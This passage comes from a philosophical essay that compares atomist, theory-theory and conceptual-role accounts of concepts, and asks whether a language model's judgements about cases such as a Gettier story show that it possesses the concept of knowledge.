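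*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, which argues against the view, draws out the same consequence. On that view, someone could have COW without HERBIVORE, and WATCH could play an almost arbitrarily strange role in someone's reasoning and still be WATCH. Likewise, a person may have the concept of knowledge even if they insist that Bob knows what Jill drives, or think that people can know things that are false.

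Even if a thinker could get any one judgement wrong, it doesn't follow that they could get them all wrong. If knowledge would never cause Sam's symbol in any circumstances, even through other people, no law would link the two, and the symbol would not be a concept of knowledge.

Fodor still has to explain why some truths seem to follow from our concepts alone. We feel no need to check, for example, that Tuesdays come before Wednesdays or that no bachelor is married. According to Horsey, Fodor offers two explanations. The first, which he takes from W. V. Quine, is that some beliefs, such as the law that force equals mass times acceleration, are so central that giving them up would require us to revise many others. The second, which he takes from Hilary Putnam, is that for some concepts, such as bachelor but not water, we think there is only one way to tell whether they apply. To find out whether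 someone is a bachelor, we have to find out whether he is an unmarried man, so "bachelors are unmarried" feels true by meaning.

Neither explanation fits the verdict on Bob very well. People have more than one way to tell whether someone knows something, since they can question him, watch what he does or check his evidence. And if we changed our minds about Bob, few of our other beliefs would have to change. An atomist will probably have to say that the verdict is just a quickly formed belief about knowledge.

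Fodor's account of doorknobs might give verdicts a larger role. He holds that to be a doorknob is to strike minds like ours as a doorknob, and he extends this to most concepts outside logic, mathematics and natural kinds. If knowledge is like this, then Bob's belief falls short of knowledge partly because it strikes people as falling short. But if knowledge is a natural phenomenon, as Kornblith thinks, people's reactions don't help make it what it is. A language model's reaction would help make knowledge what it is only if the model counted as a mind like ours. Otherwise, it could only be evidence of how the case strikes people.

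### Verdicts as evidence of reference

If horses regularly cause S in Anna, something must keep that link in place. Horsey, following Laurence and Margolis, calls this a sustaining mechanism. It may be a perceptual detector, a scientific theory, or deference to experts, and it may include beliefs. Anna can't identify a dog by its bark unless she believes that dogs bark. For an atomist, that belief helps connect her symbol to dogs but is not part of the symbol's content.

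So the atomist can reply that verdicts are good evidence of what a concept refers to, even though they don't make it refer. If S occurs in Anna when she sees horses in daylight but not when she sees cows, we have good reason to think S refers to horses.

This reply works only if the verdicts come from the mechanism that sustains the link, and they may not. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in their *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, suggest that a concept may have an atomic core that fixes its reference, plus other structure that people use to sort things. This other structure might be a prototype, roughly a summary of the features that members of a category tend to have. They point out that a prototype may have nothing to do with reference. If Sam used such a prototype to judge Bob's case, his verdict would be poor evidence of what his concept refers to.

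Unusual cases also call for care, because a mechanism can keep a concept linked to its object in ordinary life and fail elsewhere, as Anna's eyesight does at night. Gettier cases are unusual by design. Suppose that someone's mechanism for recognising knowledge checked only for a true belief and a good reason for it. It would pick out knowledge in most everyday situations, so it might well sustain the link, but it would still produce the mistaken verdict that Bob knows. That mistake would reveal a limit of the mechanism and leave open whether the person making the judgement has the concept.

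*Concepts: Where Fodor went wrong* (1999) objects that Fodor's theory makes it impossible to explain how we could know the contents of our own concepts. Sustaining mechanisms provide a partial answer. Anna could study her own verdicts and work out that S refers to horses. But she would be learning about her concept as an outside observer might, and it seems odd that she should have to investigate to find out what she is thinking about.

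### How could a model's symbol reach horses?

A model must have internal states that could serve as symbols before those symbols can be linked to anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have states that carry information about the world and affect what the model does. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's internal states whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

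So training on sequences of symbols can produce internal states that match something the sequences never describe. But Othello is a favourable case, because the moves and the rules together determine the position on the board. A text about horses does not similarly determine what horses are.

Suppose a model trained only on text has an internal state, S, that becomes active when the word "horse" appears. Horses affect S only because people write about them. If the model stopped responding to the word, horses would no longer cause S. But if people stopped writing "horse" when they saw horses, the trained model would still respond to the word. The link from horses to S thus depends on the link from the word to S, and not the other way round. By Fodor's conditions, S means the word "horse".

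Human perception faces a similar problem. If horses could affect Anna's symbol only by producing one pattern of light on her retina, Fodor's conditions would imply that she was thinking about the pattern. Many sights and sounds actually connect her to horses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may not help, because there may then be no single link on which all the others depend. A model similarly responds to many inputs, including "mare", "Pferd" and descriptions of an animal that neighs. The result therefore looks at least as much like a problem for Fodor's conditions as for models.

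### Borrowing reference from the people who wrote the text

An atomist who thinks a model can have a concept of horses would do better to count other people as part of the mechanism that sustains the concept's link to horses. Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one, because botanists could do it for him. Perhaps a model can depend in the same way on the people who wrote its training text.

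Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that words learned from text can refer. In one of their examples, a person's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms named after him. The belief is false, because Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but the person still refers to Peano, since the person's use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. A model's use of the name has a similar history. Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, takes their conclusion to be that models are indirectly grounded in the language of their training text and are therefore capable of a limited form of meaning.

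Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from an internalist standpoint, on which meaning depends mainly on what is in the speaker's mind. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general. The word "book" shows why one might hesitate. A book can weigh a kilogram and also have sold a million copies, and it is hard to find one object in the world that fits both descriptions. An internalist will say that both descriptions make sense because of speakers' concepts, and that no causal chain could explain this.

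The word "know" refers to knowledge because generations of speakers have managed to sort cases of knowledge from guesses and lucky beliefs. It isn't a name that someone introduced by pointing at an instance of knowledge. A model's use of "know" may inherit its reference from those speakers' use, but this doesn't require the model to be able to sort the cases itself.

A second difficulty is that a model's words might have meaning even if nothing inside the model has a meaning of its own. The sign "%" means percent because people agreed to use it that way, and the words a model prints might have meaning in the same way. Causal theories of content aim to explain how thoughts can have meaning without any such agreement. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about a model's words, atomists would still have to show that the model has concepts.

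A library may hold a book containing the sentence "Bob does not know". The sentence is about knowledge, but the library has made no judgement. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) first defends comparing models to libraries, arguing that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. It then raises a problem for the comparison. Suppose a user describes a newly discovered beetle and asks a model to name it, and the model prints a name nobody has used before. The name seems to refer to the beetle, yet no earlier text connects the two.

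If the model intended to name the beetle, as a librarian might, that would easily explain why the name refers to it. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can accept this explanation, since they think a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The user may also give the name its reference by accepting it. In any case, the sentence "Bob does not know" contains only familiar words. It could be about knowledge just because those words inherit their meaning from human use, so its reference is no evidence that the model has judged anything.

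### Two worlds with the same words

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that a model trained on text can't understand any of its words. He treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of concepts and words. Then he imagines two communities in worlds so different that they share no concepts at all. By coincidence they have the same number of concepts, use the same words for them, and put the words together with the same probabilities:

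P(next word | preceding text) ≈ P′(next word | preceding text).

In one world "horse" means horse, and in the other it means something we have never encountered. A model learns only the probabilities, and these don't determine which of the two the word means. Nissani concludes that the model's words have no connection to concepts, and so no meaning.

Nissani's argument depends on whether two communities could have the same word statistics but entirely different concepts. Nissani relies on the principle that what exists is possible, but this shows only that one community with these statistics is possible. Real text contains sums, calendars and proofs, and if a word behaved exactly like "seven" in all of them, it is hard to see what it could mean except seven. It is easier to imagine another meaning for "horse", though, and the argument is still serious if it works for words like that.

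The larger problem is that "the word doesn't refer" doesn't follow from "the model can't tell". Nobody can tell from the photograph whether it shows Judy or Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy. Similarly, a model trained on text from our world has learned "horse" from people who deal with horses. If reference depends on causal history, as atomists think, the text's origin can make the model's word refer to horses, even though the text's statistics fit both worlds and the model can't rule out the other one.

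Atomism gives a less comfortable answer if half of the training text comes from each world. The Encyclopedia discusses a similar problem with "jade", a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a thinker can't distinguish them, anything that stopped one from causing her symbol would stop the other too. Neither link is more basic, so Fodor's conditions assign the symbol to neither mineral. They would presumably also give "horse" no single meaning in a model trained on this mixture.

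Nissani thinks people avoid the ambiguity because they learn concepts from the world along with the words. But contact with the world may not remove every ambiguity. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan points out that the causal relations that are supposed to connect a thought to cows also connect it to stages in the lives of cows. Nissani's further claim that current models contain no representations of concepts is also open to doubt. Training produced internal states in Othello-GPT that matched a board, although nobody had built one into the model.

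### What a model's verdict would show

Suppose we train one model in each of Nissani's worlds. Because the two texts match, the two models could be identical inside. Given the story of Bob, each prints "Bob does not know". If atomism is true, "know" may express different concepts in the two models, but this difference doesn't affect the answer, which both models produce by the same internal process.

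This makes it hard for an atomist to say that content explains a verdict. The same difficulty arises with people's verdicts, since Sam could have an exact double in another world. The atomist can say that content explains what the verdict is about and whether it is correct. The sustaining mechanism comes closest to explaining the verdict itself, if it both keeps the concept linked to knowledge and produces the verdict.

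A model may not have such a mechanism of its own. Its only link to knowledge may be through the people who wrote its training text, and in that case we could learn very little from its verdicts. Its verdict on Bob may be no more than their testimony, like the answer Tom took from his lecturer. A wrong verdict would not show that it lacked the concept either, because Putnam could be wrong about which trees are elms and still be thinking about elms.

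The model's judgements would tell us more if it could itself distinguish knowledge from lucky belief in a large set of new stories, including both ordinary cases and Gettier cases. If it did well on the ordinary cases but failed on the Gettier cases, it could still have the concept, with a mechanism that works only in familiar conditions. If it did well on both, we would have good evidence that its concept refers to knowledge, and some reason to trust its judgement about Bob. An atomist would still take this only as evidence of a reliable link to knowledge, which a thinker can have while believing almost anything about what knowledge is.

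## If a concept is part of a theory, are judgements about cases more than beliefs?

Theory-theory holds that a concept gets its identity from the part it plays in explaining things, such as why skunks smell and why their young grow up to be skunks. It therefore denies the atomist's claim that someone can have the concept of a skunk whatever they believe about skunks. If theory-theory is right, a judgement about an animal applies the thinker's theory of animals to a case. But theories can be false, so it isn't obvious why such a judgement should count as an intuition rather than just another belief.

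### What holds a concept together

Theory-theory developed partly in reaction to the idea that concepts are prototypes. A prototype of a sports car might list a big engine, a sleek shape, a loud noise and a high price, but it leaves out how they are connected. The engine explains the noise, the engine and shape explain the speed, and the speed helps explain the price. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that connections like these make a concept coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* points out that there are no such connections among things that are either electrons or clown wigs.

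Psychologists disagree about how much knowledge amounts to a theory. Murphy and Medin count almost any body of knowledge, while Susan Carey thinks people have only a dozen or so theories. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff require a theory to go beyond the evidence, usually by describing hidden causes, and to have parts that fit together. It must explain things and make predictions, including about matters nobody had in mind when they formed it. Evidence must also be able to change the theory. People may at first dismiss conflicting results or patch the theory to fit them, but they should eventually replace it if a better one is available.

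Almost everyone agrees that concepts occur in theories. Carey makes the stronger claim that a concept's role in a theory determines which concept it is. She found that four-year-olds explain eating and breathing mainly by people's needs, wishes and customs, and that their understanding of the body changes greatly by age eleven. If she is right about concepts, a young child may not have an adult's concept of an animal, although both use the word "animal". Another psychologist, Frank Keil, suggested that most concepts are themselves small theories. But theories consist of thoughts, and concepts are components of thoughts, so a concept can't be the theory it is part of.

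A theory can also determine what a concept refers to. Laurence and Margolis describe a method from the philosophy of science that treats a theoretical term as short for a description of its role. Suppose that T(knowledge) states everything a person's everyday theory of the mind claims about knowledge. Replace the word with a variable, and the theory implies that:

knowledge = the one thing x such that T(x).

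T might include the claims that people gain knowledge by seeing things and by being told about them, that nobody can know something false, and that when someone knows a fact by seeing it, the fact helps to explain why they believe it. Someone could extend the last claim to other knowledge of everyday facts. On that theory, Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car, because her Pontiac makes his belief true but doesn't help to explain why he holds it. He would believe the same thing if she had replaced the Buick with a Toyota. Someone whose theory lacked the extended claim might say that Bob knows.

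### The raccoon that looked like a skunk

Keil's best-known experiments, published in 1989, test whether children judge an animal by its appearance or by a theory. He told children of about five, seven and nine that doctors had shaved a raccoon, dyed its fur black with a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. He showed them a picture of the result, which looked like a skunk, and asked what the animal was. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while most of the oldest said it was still a raccoon. The seven-year-olds came in between. Other stories were about altered artefacts. When someone turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, for example, children of all three ages mostly accepted that it had become a bird feeder.

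The older children accepted the new bird feeder, so they weren't just ignoring changes in appearance. They seem to have thought that an animal's origin or inner nature makes it what it is, whereas what an artefact is depends more on its form and use. Psychologists call this view of animals psychological essentialism, and it doesn't require any knowledge of genetics. Medin and Andrew Ortony suggested that people often have only an "essence placeholder", roughly the belief that something inside a skunk makes it a skunk, whatever that turns out to be.

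Younger children may have the beginnings of the same theory. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds about things that had lost their insides or outsides. Laurence and Margolis report that the children judged 72 per cent of the time that something without its insides, such as a dog without its blood and bones, was no longer the same kind of thing. They judged 65 per cent of the time that something without its outside, such as a dog without its fur, was still the same kind of thing. Guessing would presumably give about 50 per cent, so the children gave more weight to insides but were far from consistent. Keil's operation may have been harder for young children because it gave the raccoon the features of another familiar animal.

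Adults also give extra weight to features that cause other features. In experiments by Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues, people read about an invented kind of animal that eats fruit, has sticky feet and builds nests in trees. They learned that eating fruit tends to cause the sticky feet, which allow the animal to build in trees. They were more willing to count an animal as one of this kind if it didn't build in trees than if it didn't eat fruit. Because the kind was invented, they couldn't have learned from experience which features mattered most. This result doesn't appear in every study. Later work by Bob Rehder suggests that people also consider whether an animal's features fit together as the causal story predicts, so a missing effect can also count against including the animal.

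These results mostly concern considered judgements. According to Laurence and Margolis, people may use a different process for quick sorting, and many psychologists probably accept a mixed view on which a prototype handles quick judgements and a theory handles careful ones. If a model must answer immediately, its answer may therefore come from something like a prototype even if it also has a theory. But letting it reason in writing first brings back the worry that it is deriving its verdict from a principle it has read. A better test would require immediate answers about cases where appearance and theory support different verdicts, like the raccoon.

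### A verdict can express understanding and still be false

Suppose a nine-year-old says that the altered animal is a raccoon because its parents were raccoons. Nobody has told her the answer, but it follows from how she explains what makes an animal the kind it is. If theory-theory is right, her theory determines which concept she has, so her verdict expresses her understanding of that concept. The verdict is also a belief, and it could be wrong if biology worked differently.

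Likewise, if Sam's theory of the mind implies that Bob doesn't know, Sam's verdict on Bob is no more certain than the theory. But Maya's remembered answer and Ruth's rule about philosophers' stories don't express understanding in this way, because neither comes from a theory of knowledge.

Theory-theory makes it harder to distinguish experience that enables a concept from experience that supplies evidence. People build and revise theories in response to evidence, so the experience that gives a child the concept of an animal is also evidence for her beliefs about animals. We can keep a narrower version of the distinction, because a model could learn a theory of knowledge from text and apply it to Bob without any evidence of how people judge his case.

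### The concept and what we believe about its object

Some philosophers object that theory-theory confuses concepts with conceptions. In *Experimental Philosophy, Conceptual Analysis, and Metasemantics*, Turner describes a concept as what we use to think about a thing, and a conception as a cluster of beliefs about what that thing is essentially like. Many people's conception of solidity includes the belief that solid things have no empty space inside them. According to physics, a table is mostly empty space (Turner sets aside complications from quantum physics). We conclude that our conception of solidity was wrong, not that tables aren't solid. The conception couldn't have been wrong in this way if it settled what the concept applied to.

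Even a very basic theory can contain such a mistake. Laurence and Margolis note that people seem to assume, from infancy, that one physical object can't act on another without touching it. Gravity acts at a distance, so the assumption is false, but people who have never studied physics still think about physical objects. If they had a different concept, a physics teacher who told them about gravity would be changing the subject rather than correcting them.

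Theories can also contain too little to fix what a concept refers to. Someone may believe only that some hidden feature makes dogs dogs and another makes antelopes antelopes. With the names removed, the two theories are almost the same, so neither picks out one kind of animal. To fix the reference of such concepts, a theory-theorist could add a causal link of the kind that atomists rely on. The theory would then no longer fix reference by itself, but it could still explain how people judge.

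Edouard Machery rejects even this compromise in the discussion of Piccinini's *Two Kinds of Concept*. He argues that psychologists study the knowledge people retrieve when they sort things and draw conclusions about them, while philosophers study whatever allows people to think about those things at all. Because a person can think about dogs without a theory of dogs, he concludes that the two groups are studying different things and calling both concepts. Piccinini replies that one can accept this account of what each group studies and still reject the conclusion. Perhaps the same mental representation holds the knowledge and makes the thoughts possible, with deference to experts correcting the gaps in what an individual knows.

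If Machery is right, Keil's results are evidence about children's beliefs but don't show whether those beliefs belong to the concept of a raccoon. The same would be true of a model's verdicts. Turner offers a middle way. He imagines an ideal interpreter who knows every fact except what our concepts mean, and who assigns them the meanings that make best sense of how we think and act. The interpreter tries to make our conceptions true, but must also respect our other judgements. For example, she accepts that we are wrong about empty space because otherwise we would be wrong about nearly every table and rock. She also gives some beliefs more weight than others. The idea that people can know only what is true may be more central to our conception of knowledge than the idea that they must believe what they know. On this account, a verdict on Bob is evidence about what "knowledge" means, though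 the interpreter may overrule it.

### Does the concept settle new cases in advance?

When physicists discovered that tables are mostly empty space, did people's concept of solidity already commit them to saying that tables were solid anyway? David Chalmers and Frank Jackson think that concepts do commit us in this way. On their view, someone who has a concept and receives a full enough description of the world can work out what the concept applies to, if she reasons well. She can have the concept of solidity without knowing that tables are mostly empty space, as long as she would reasonably judge that they are solid on learning this and the other relevant facts.

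Stephen Yablo doubts that concepts contain such detailed instructions. The history of "atom" shows why. Scientists once believed that atoms were the smallest pieces of matter and had no parts. When they discovered smaller particles, they could have said that atoms didn't exist, or that the new particles were the real atoms. Instead, they kept the word for the things chemists had been studying and gave up the belief that atoms had no parts. Nothing in the earlier concept seems to have required this choice.

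Chalmers and Jackson could answer that earlier chemists would have made the same choice if they had learned everything at once, including how useful atoms would remain in explaining chemical reactions. But this doesn't show that their old concept already determined the choice. The chemists might have been revising the concept because they wanted one that matched the causes of what they observed. That would be a good reason to revise it, even if the revision didn't follow from the old concept. This fits theory-theory well, since scientists can have good reasons for changing a theory that don't come from the theory itself.

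This means that a model's verdict can change for more than one reason. Suppose we tell a model that biologists have found that every known skunk grew from a raccoon embryo infected by a virus. If it changes its answer about the altered raccoon, it may be applying a theory it already had, or it may be revising that theory. Either would be a better sign of understanding than repeating that a raccoon is always a raccoon. It would still matter whether the model used the new fact elsewhere, for instance to predict what would happen if the virus disappeared.

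### If every belief counts, do any two people share a concept?

Suppose that Anna believes all animals are purely physical, and Sam believes that some have souls. If every belief about animals belongs to the theory that constitutes the concept, Anna and Sam have different concepts of an animal. When Sam says "Animals can have souls" and Anna says "No, they can't", they aren't disagreeing, because each is talking about something slightly different. Nor could Sam simply change his mind, since his old belief and his new one would contain different concepts. (The same problem returns for accounts that define content by every inference a thinker would make.)

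A common reply is that similar concepts are enough. On one version, two concepts are similar if they share enough features. If Fₐ and Fₛ are the sets of features in Anna's and Sam's concepts, we could measure their similarity as:

number of features in both Fₐ and Fₛ ÷ number of features in either.

But to count the shared features, we must know when Anna's feature MOVES is the same as Sam's. Features are concepts too, so the measure assumes that Anna and Sam already share some concepts exactly. Laurence and Margolis, following Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, think this defeats the usual appeals to similarity. One could instead compare the pattern of relations among each person's concepts, without first matching their features. This avoids the problem only if there is just one way to match the patterns, and simple patterns can often be matched in several ways.

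Another reply is that only a concept's core has to stay the same. The psychologist Lance Rips proposed that a concept has two parts, a theory that can change and a mental symbol that stays the same. Laurence and Margolis object that a symbol can keep its form while its meaning changes. For example, if a word means "electron" today and "ice cream" next year, next year's sentences containing it won't be about electrons. So Rips would have to explain what keeps the symbol's meaning fixed while the theory changes.

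The core could also be part of the theory. Anna and Sam would share the concept of an animal if they agreed on a few central claims, perhaps that animals are living things that move and feed themselves, and they could then disagree about souls. It is hard to say which claims are central without just choosing those that seem true by definition. Turner offers a partial test: would the thinker stop using the concept if she gave up the claim? Someone persuaded that all solid things contain empty space would still call tables solid, so the claim that solid things have no empty space in them is less central than it looked. But if she were persuaded that people can know falsehoods, she might well stop finding any use for "know". The test rightly allows for degrees, but people are often poor at predicting what they would give up.

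A language model learns from text by people with very different theories, including doctors who blamed disease on bad air and doctors who blame it on germs. A model that can continue either doctor's notes has learned about both theories, but this doesn't show that it has one theory of its own, or that its concept of disease combines the two. A verdict expresses the model's own theory only if that theory guides its answers across different tasks and styles. Otherwise, the verdict reflects only the theory that suits the prompt.

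### Does a model have theories or only good guesses?

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) offer one way to ask whether a model has anything like a theory. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give relevant and mostly true answers over a wide range of tasks. People usually have more than this, because they answer using a world model, an inner structure that represents the causes at work in some part of the world. For example, a person can judge that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box on a ball by imagining what each object would do.

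A world model must preserve the structure of what it represents. In a simple case, let s be a state of the world, W(s) the state that follows it, and h(s) the internal state that represents s. If M is the process that carries one internal state to the next, then:

h(W(s)) = M(h(s)).

The system reaches the same internal state whether it predicts what will happen or waits and represents the result. This structure meets some of Gopnik and Meltzoff's conditions for a theory, since it goes beyond the evidence and makes predictions. A full theory would also explain things and change in response to counterevidence.

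Predicting text could produce a world model because a model can't store all its training text word for word, and describing whatever produced the text can be an efficient way to compress it. Yildirim and Paul admit that this is speculative. Their best evidence comes from the Othello network. When researchers changed its internal record of the board, its predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using the record. But the network was trained on more than a million games in a small domain, where every square had its own symbol.

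The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. One study that Yildirim and Paul describe compared how similar colours look to people with how similarly language models represented the words for them. The correlation was only about 0.2, although colours have a fairly simple structure and people write about them often. In another study, models including GPT-3 received a few examples from one part of the colour range and did better than chance on the rest. This suggests the models had learned something about how colours are related. But a theory of colour would also explain why a red car looks black under some street lights, and arranging colours by similarity doesn't test whether a model can explain that.

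Yildirim and Paul also tested GPT-4 on the ball and the box. It gave the right answer in all ten trials. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer in eight of ten trials. The new words didn't change how the objects would balance, so the earlier correct answers are poor evidence that GPT-4 was using a theory of balance. Newer models may well pass this test, but passing it would show little on its own because the example has been in print since 2023.

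Other systems have done well for reasons that had little to do with the causes involved. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a program that learned to play a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. It seems to have relied on patterns of pixels without learning what a paddle or a ball was. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* reports an MIT study in which models gave nearly flawless driving directions but failed when something unexpected changed. The city map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained impossible structures. Many local rules of thumb can produce good directions on familiar routes, but drivers need a coherent map to find their way when a street closes.

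Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject Yildirim and Paul's proposal altogether. They compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home although people use it to get there. In their main example, someone repeatedly sees green, yellow and red lights appear on a wall in that order. She can predict the next colour without understanding that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues conclude that no amount of prediction can give a system the idea of cause and effect. They think people get that idea by acting for their own purposes and watching others do the same.

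The lights show that predicting a sequence is different from understanding its cause. But besides sequences of events, training text contains reports of what people did and what happened next, such as "The council switched off the traffic light and the colours vanished from the wall". A model that learned from many such reports would have information about causes that the person watching the wall lacks. Goddu and colleagues would answer that information about causes is not yet a grasp of causation. They may be right, but a theory of a domain doesn't always require acting in it, since astronomers had theories of the stars long before anyone could act on one. The objection is strongest against a system that has never acted on anything. It is harder to apply to a model that can run a program and try something else when it fails, although they would probably say that the model is still doing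 our task and not its own.

Whether or not a model counts as an agent, we can ask whether its verdict on Bob is part of a theory. If it immediately answers that Bob does not know, we could then ask what Bob would have believed if Jill had bought a Toyota, and what would have to happen for him to find out about the Pontiac. A model with a theory of knowledge should give answers that fit its verdict, including for new characters in unfamiliar situations. If it gets the verdict right but answers that Bob would have noticed the Toyota, the verdict probably didn't come from such a theory.

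## If a concept's content is its role in thinking, which judgements show that a model has it?

Suppose Anna accepts that it is raining and accepts that it is cold, but sees no reason to accept that it is raining and cold. Unless she were joking, we would doubt that she understands "and". Conceptual-role accounts explain this doubt. On these accounts, a concept's role in thinking fixes its content, so someone who never thinks in the way "and" requires doesn't have the concept. Making certain judgements is then part of having a concept, whereas for an atomist a judgement is at most evidence that the thinker has it.

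### Harman, Block and Peacocke

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed the best-known versions of this view in the 1970s and 1980s. Harman counted perception and action, as well as inference, as parts of a concept's role. The role of the concept RED, for example, includes leading people to judge that a ripe tomato is red when they see it, and to brake when they judge that a traffic light is red.

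Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, borrow Block's example of the law that force equals mass times acceleration. The law doesn't quite define any of its three terms, but it relates them to one another. Most people who use it can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about force still have meaning. This view resembles theory-theory, except that a concept's role doesn't have to belong to a theory that explains anything. The word "and", for example, has a precise role in inference without explaining anything.

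Christopher Peacocke used "and" to show what a complete account of one concept would look like. He calls it a possession condition, because it states what a thinker must do to possess the concept. Let C stand for a concept that joins two thoughts. C is the concept of conjunction if possessing it requires the thinker to find these steps compelling:

1. from p together with q, infer p C q;
2. from p C q, infer p;
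3. from p C q, infer q.

She must find these steps compelling because of their form, whatever p and q are about. The steps must also be primitively compelling, meaning she doesn't accept them on the basis of something else. Someone who infers p from "p and q" only because a lecturer said it was valid doesn't meet the condition, just as Tom's verdict on Bob doesn't express his understanding of knowledge.

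If we assume that the steps never lead from truth to falsehood, they also determine when the combined thought is true. When p and q are both true, step 1 makes p C q true. When p is false, p C q must be false too, or step 2 would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Step 3 gives the same result for q. So p C q is true when both parts are true and false otherwise, which is the truth table for "and". Peacocke gets this result without a causal link between the concept and conjunction, and it is hard to see what such a link would be.

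Fodor objected that accounts of this kind are circular, because nobody can infer p from "p and q" without already being able to think "p and q". Peacocke can answer that he isn't explaining how people acquire the concept. He describes a pattern of inference with the letter C in place of the concept, then says which concept has that pattern.

Philosophers don't agree on a possession condition for KNOW. An obvious candidate is the inference from "Bob knows that Jill drives an American car" to "Jill drives an American car". Suppose that the condition also includes the inference from "Bob is right only by luck" to "Bob doesn't know". Then once Sam notices that Bob was right only by luck, having the concept is enough for him to conclude that Bob doesn't know. This connects content to intuition more directly than atomism or theory-theory can. But if the condition doesn't include the inference about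 luck, Sam could reject the standard verdict and still have the concept. We can't tell which verdicts express understanding until we know which inferences the condition includes.

### Which inferences belong to the concept?

If every inference counts towards a concept's content, hardly any two people share a concept. Theory-theory faced the same problem with beliefs. Fodor and Lepore pressed this objection, and Grabarczyk and Ciecierski describe the instability of meaning as one of the biggest problems for such holistic theories. It would be especially awkward for language models, because post-training changes many of a model's inferences. The base model and the post-trained model might not share a single concept, and neither could share one with us.

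If only some inferences determine a concept's content, we need a principled way to separate them from the rest. From "he is a bachelor" people infer that he is unmarried, and some also infer that he is untidy. W. V. Quine asked what makes the difference. We can't answer that "bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning, since meaning is what we are trying to explain. Saying that nobody would give it up isn't much help either, because scientists have given up claims that once seemed true by definition, such as the claim that atoms have no parts. The line is also hard to draw for the law of force, which Block uses to illustrate how "force" gets its meaning but Quine treats as just a very central belief. Physicists later found that the law fails for objects moving close to the speed of light, and it is hard to say whether they changed the concept of force or corrected a belief about it.

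Paul Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is true purely because of what it means, but argues that understanding a sentence can be enough to justify believing it. His main example is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and p to q. Any argument for this rule would probably have to use it, so if every way of reasoning needed an argument to justify it, nobody could justify this one. Boghossian thinks we can be justified in using the rule without an argument, because someone with no disposition to reason this way wouldn't have the concept IF. A thinker can't be at fault for an inference she must be willing to make to have the thought at all.

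This can't be true of every rule. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules: from p, infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer q. Anyone who followed them could infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white". Boghossian therefore limits his claim to concepts that aren't defective, and has to explain what makes a concept defective.

He can also answer Quine by pointing out that if a concept's role in thinking fixes its content, and not every inference is part of that role, then some inferences are, whether or not we can list them. That is a fair reply to someone who already accepts a conceptual-role account, but Fodor would take the missing list as a reason to reject the account.

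Rives (2005), in *Concepts: Taking Psychological Explanation Seriously*, argues that we should distinguish the inferences that make up a concept from other inferences if doing so helps psychology explain how people think. For example, people stop calling a man a bachelor when they learn that he is married, but not when they learn that he is tidy. Rives also disputes Peacocke's view that some possession conditions must mention knowledge, and thinks that they need only mention judgement. This version still requires a model to make judgements, but it is the easiest to apply, because researchers can find out which of the model's answers depend on which others without first deciding whether it knows anything.

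### Competent speakers who reject "every vixen is a vixen"

Timothy Williamson argues that understanding a sentence never guarantees agreement with it, even if it is as trivial as "Every vixen is a vixen". *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of seminar notes on his argument, describes two characters who reject the vixen sentence.

Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that at least one F exists. He also believes a conspiracy theory according to which there are no foxes. In symbols, he reads the sentence as:

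∃x Vx ∧ ∀x (Vx → Vx).

He denies the part before the "∧", so he thinks the whole sentence is false.

Stephen's objection comes from his views about vagueness. Some distant ancestor of today's vixens was presumably neither clearly a vixen nor clearly not one. On one standard method, truths have the value 1, falsehoods 0 and borderline claims ½, and "if p then q" has the value max(1 − p, q). For the borderline animal, "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" has the value max(½, ½), which is ½. Since this instance isn't true, the generalisation "every vixen is a vixen" isn't true either.

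Williamson asks us to imagine that Peter and Stephen have both published articles on the logic of "every" and firmly intend to use the word with its ordinary meaning. They seem to be competent speakers who understand the word but hold some odd opinions.

The logician Vann McGee offered counterexamples to modus ponens, including one from the American presidential election of 1980. Polls before the election put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew this had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. Modus ponens takes us from these beliefs to "If it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson", which they had no reason to believe, since Carter was far ahead of Anderson. Most logicians think McGee is wrong,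 but nobody thinks he doesn't understand "if". So Boghossian can't require everyone who has the concept to accept every instance of the rule.

He can require a disposition instead. A glass packed in foam won't break when you drop it, but it is still fragile, because the foam only masks its disposition to break. Perhaps Peter is disposed to accept "every vixen is a vixen" and his theories mask the disposition. Having the concept would then require only that a thinker would make the inference if she considered it and saw no reason not to.

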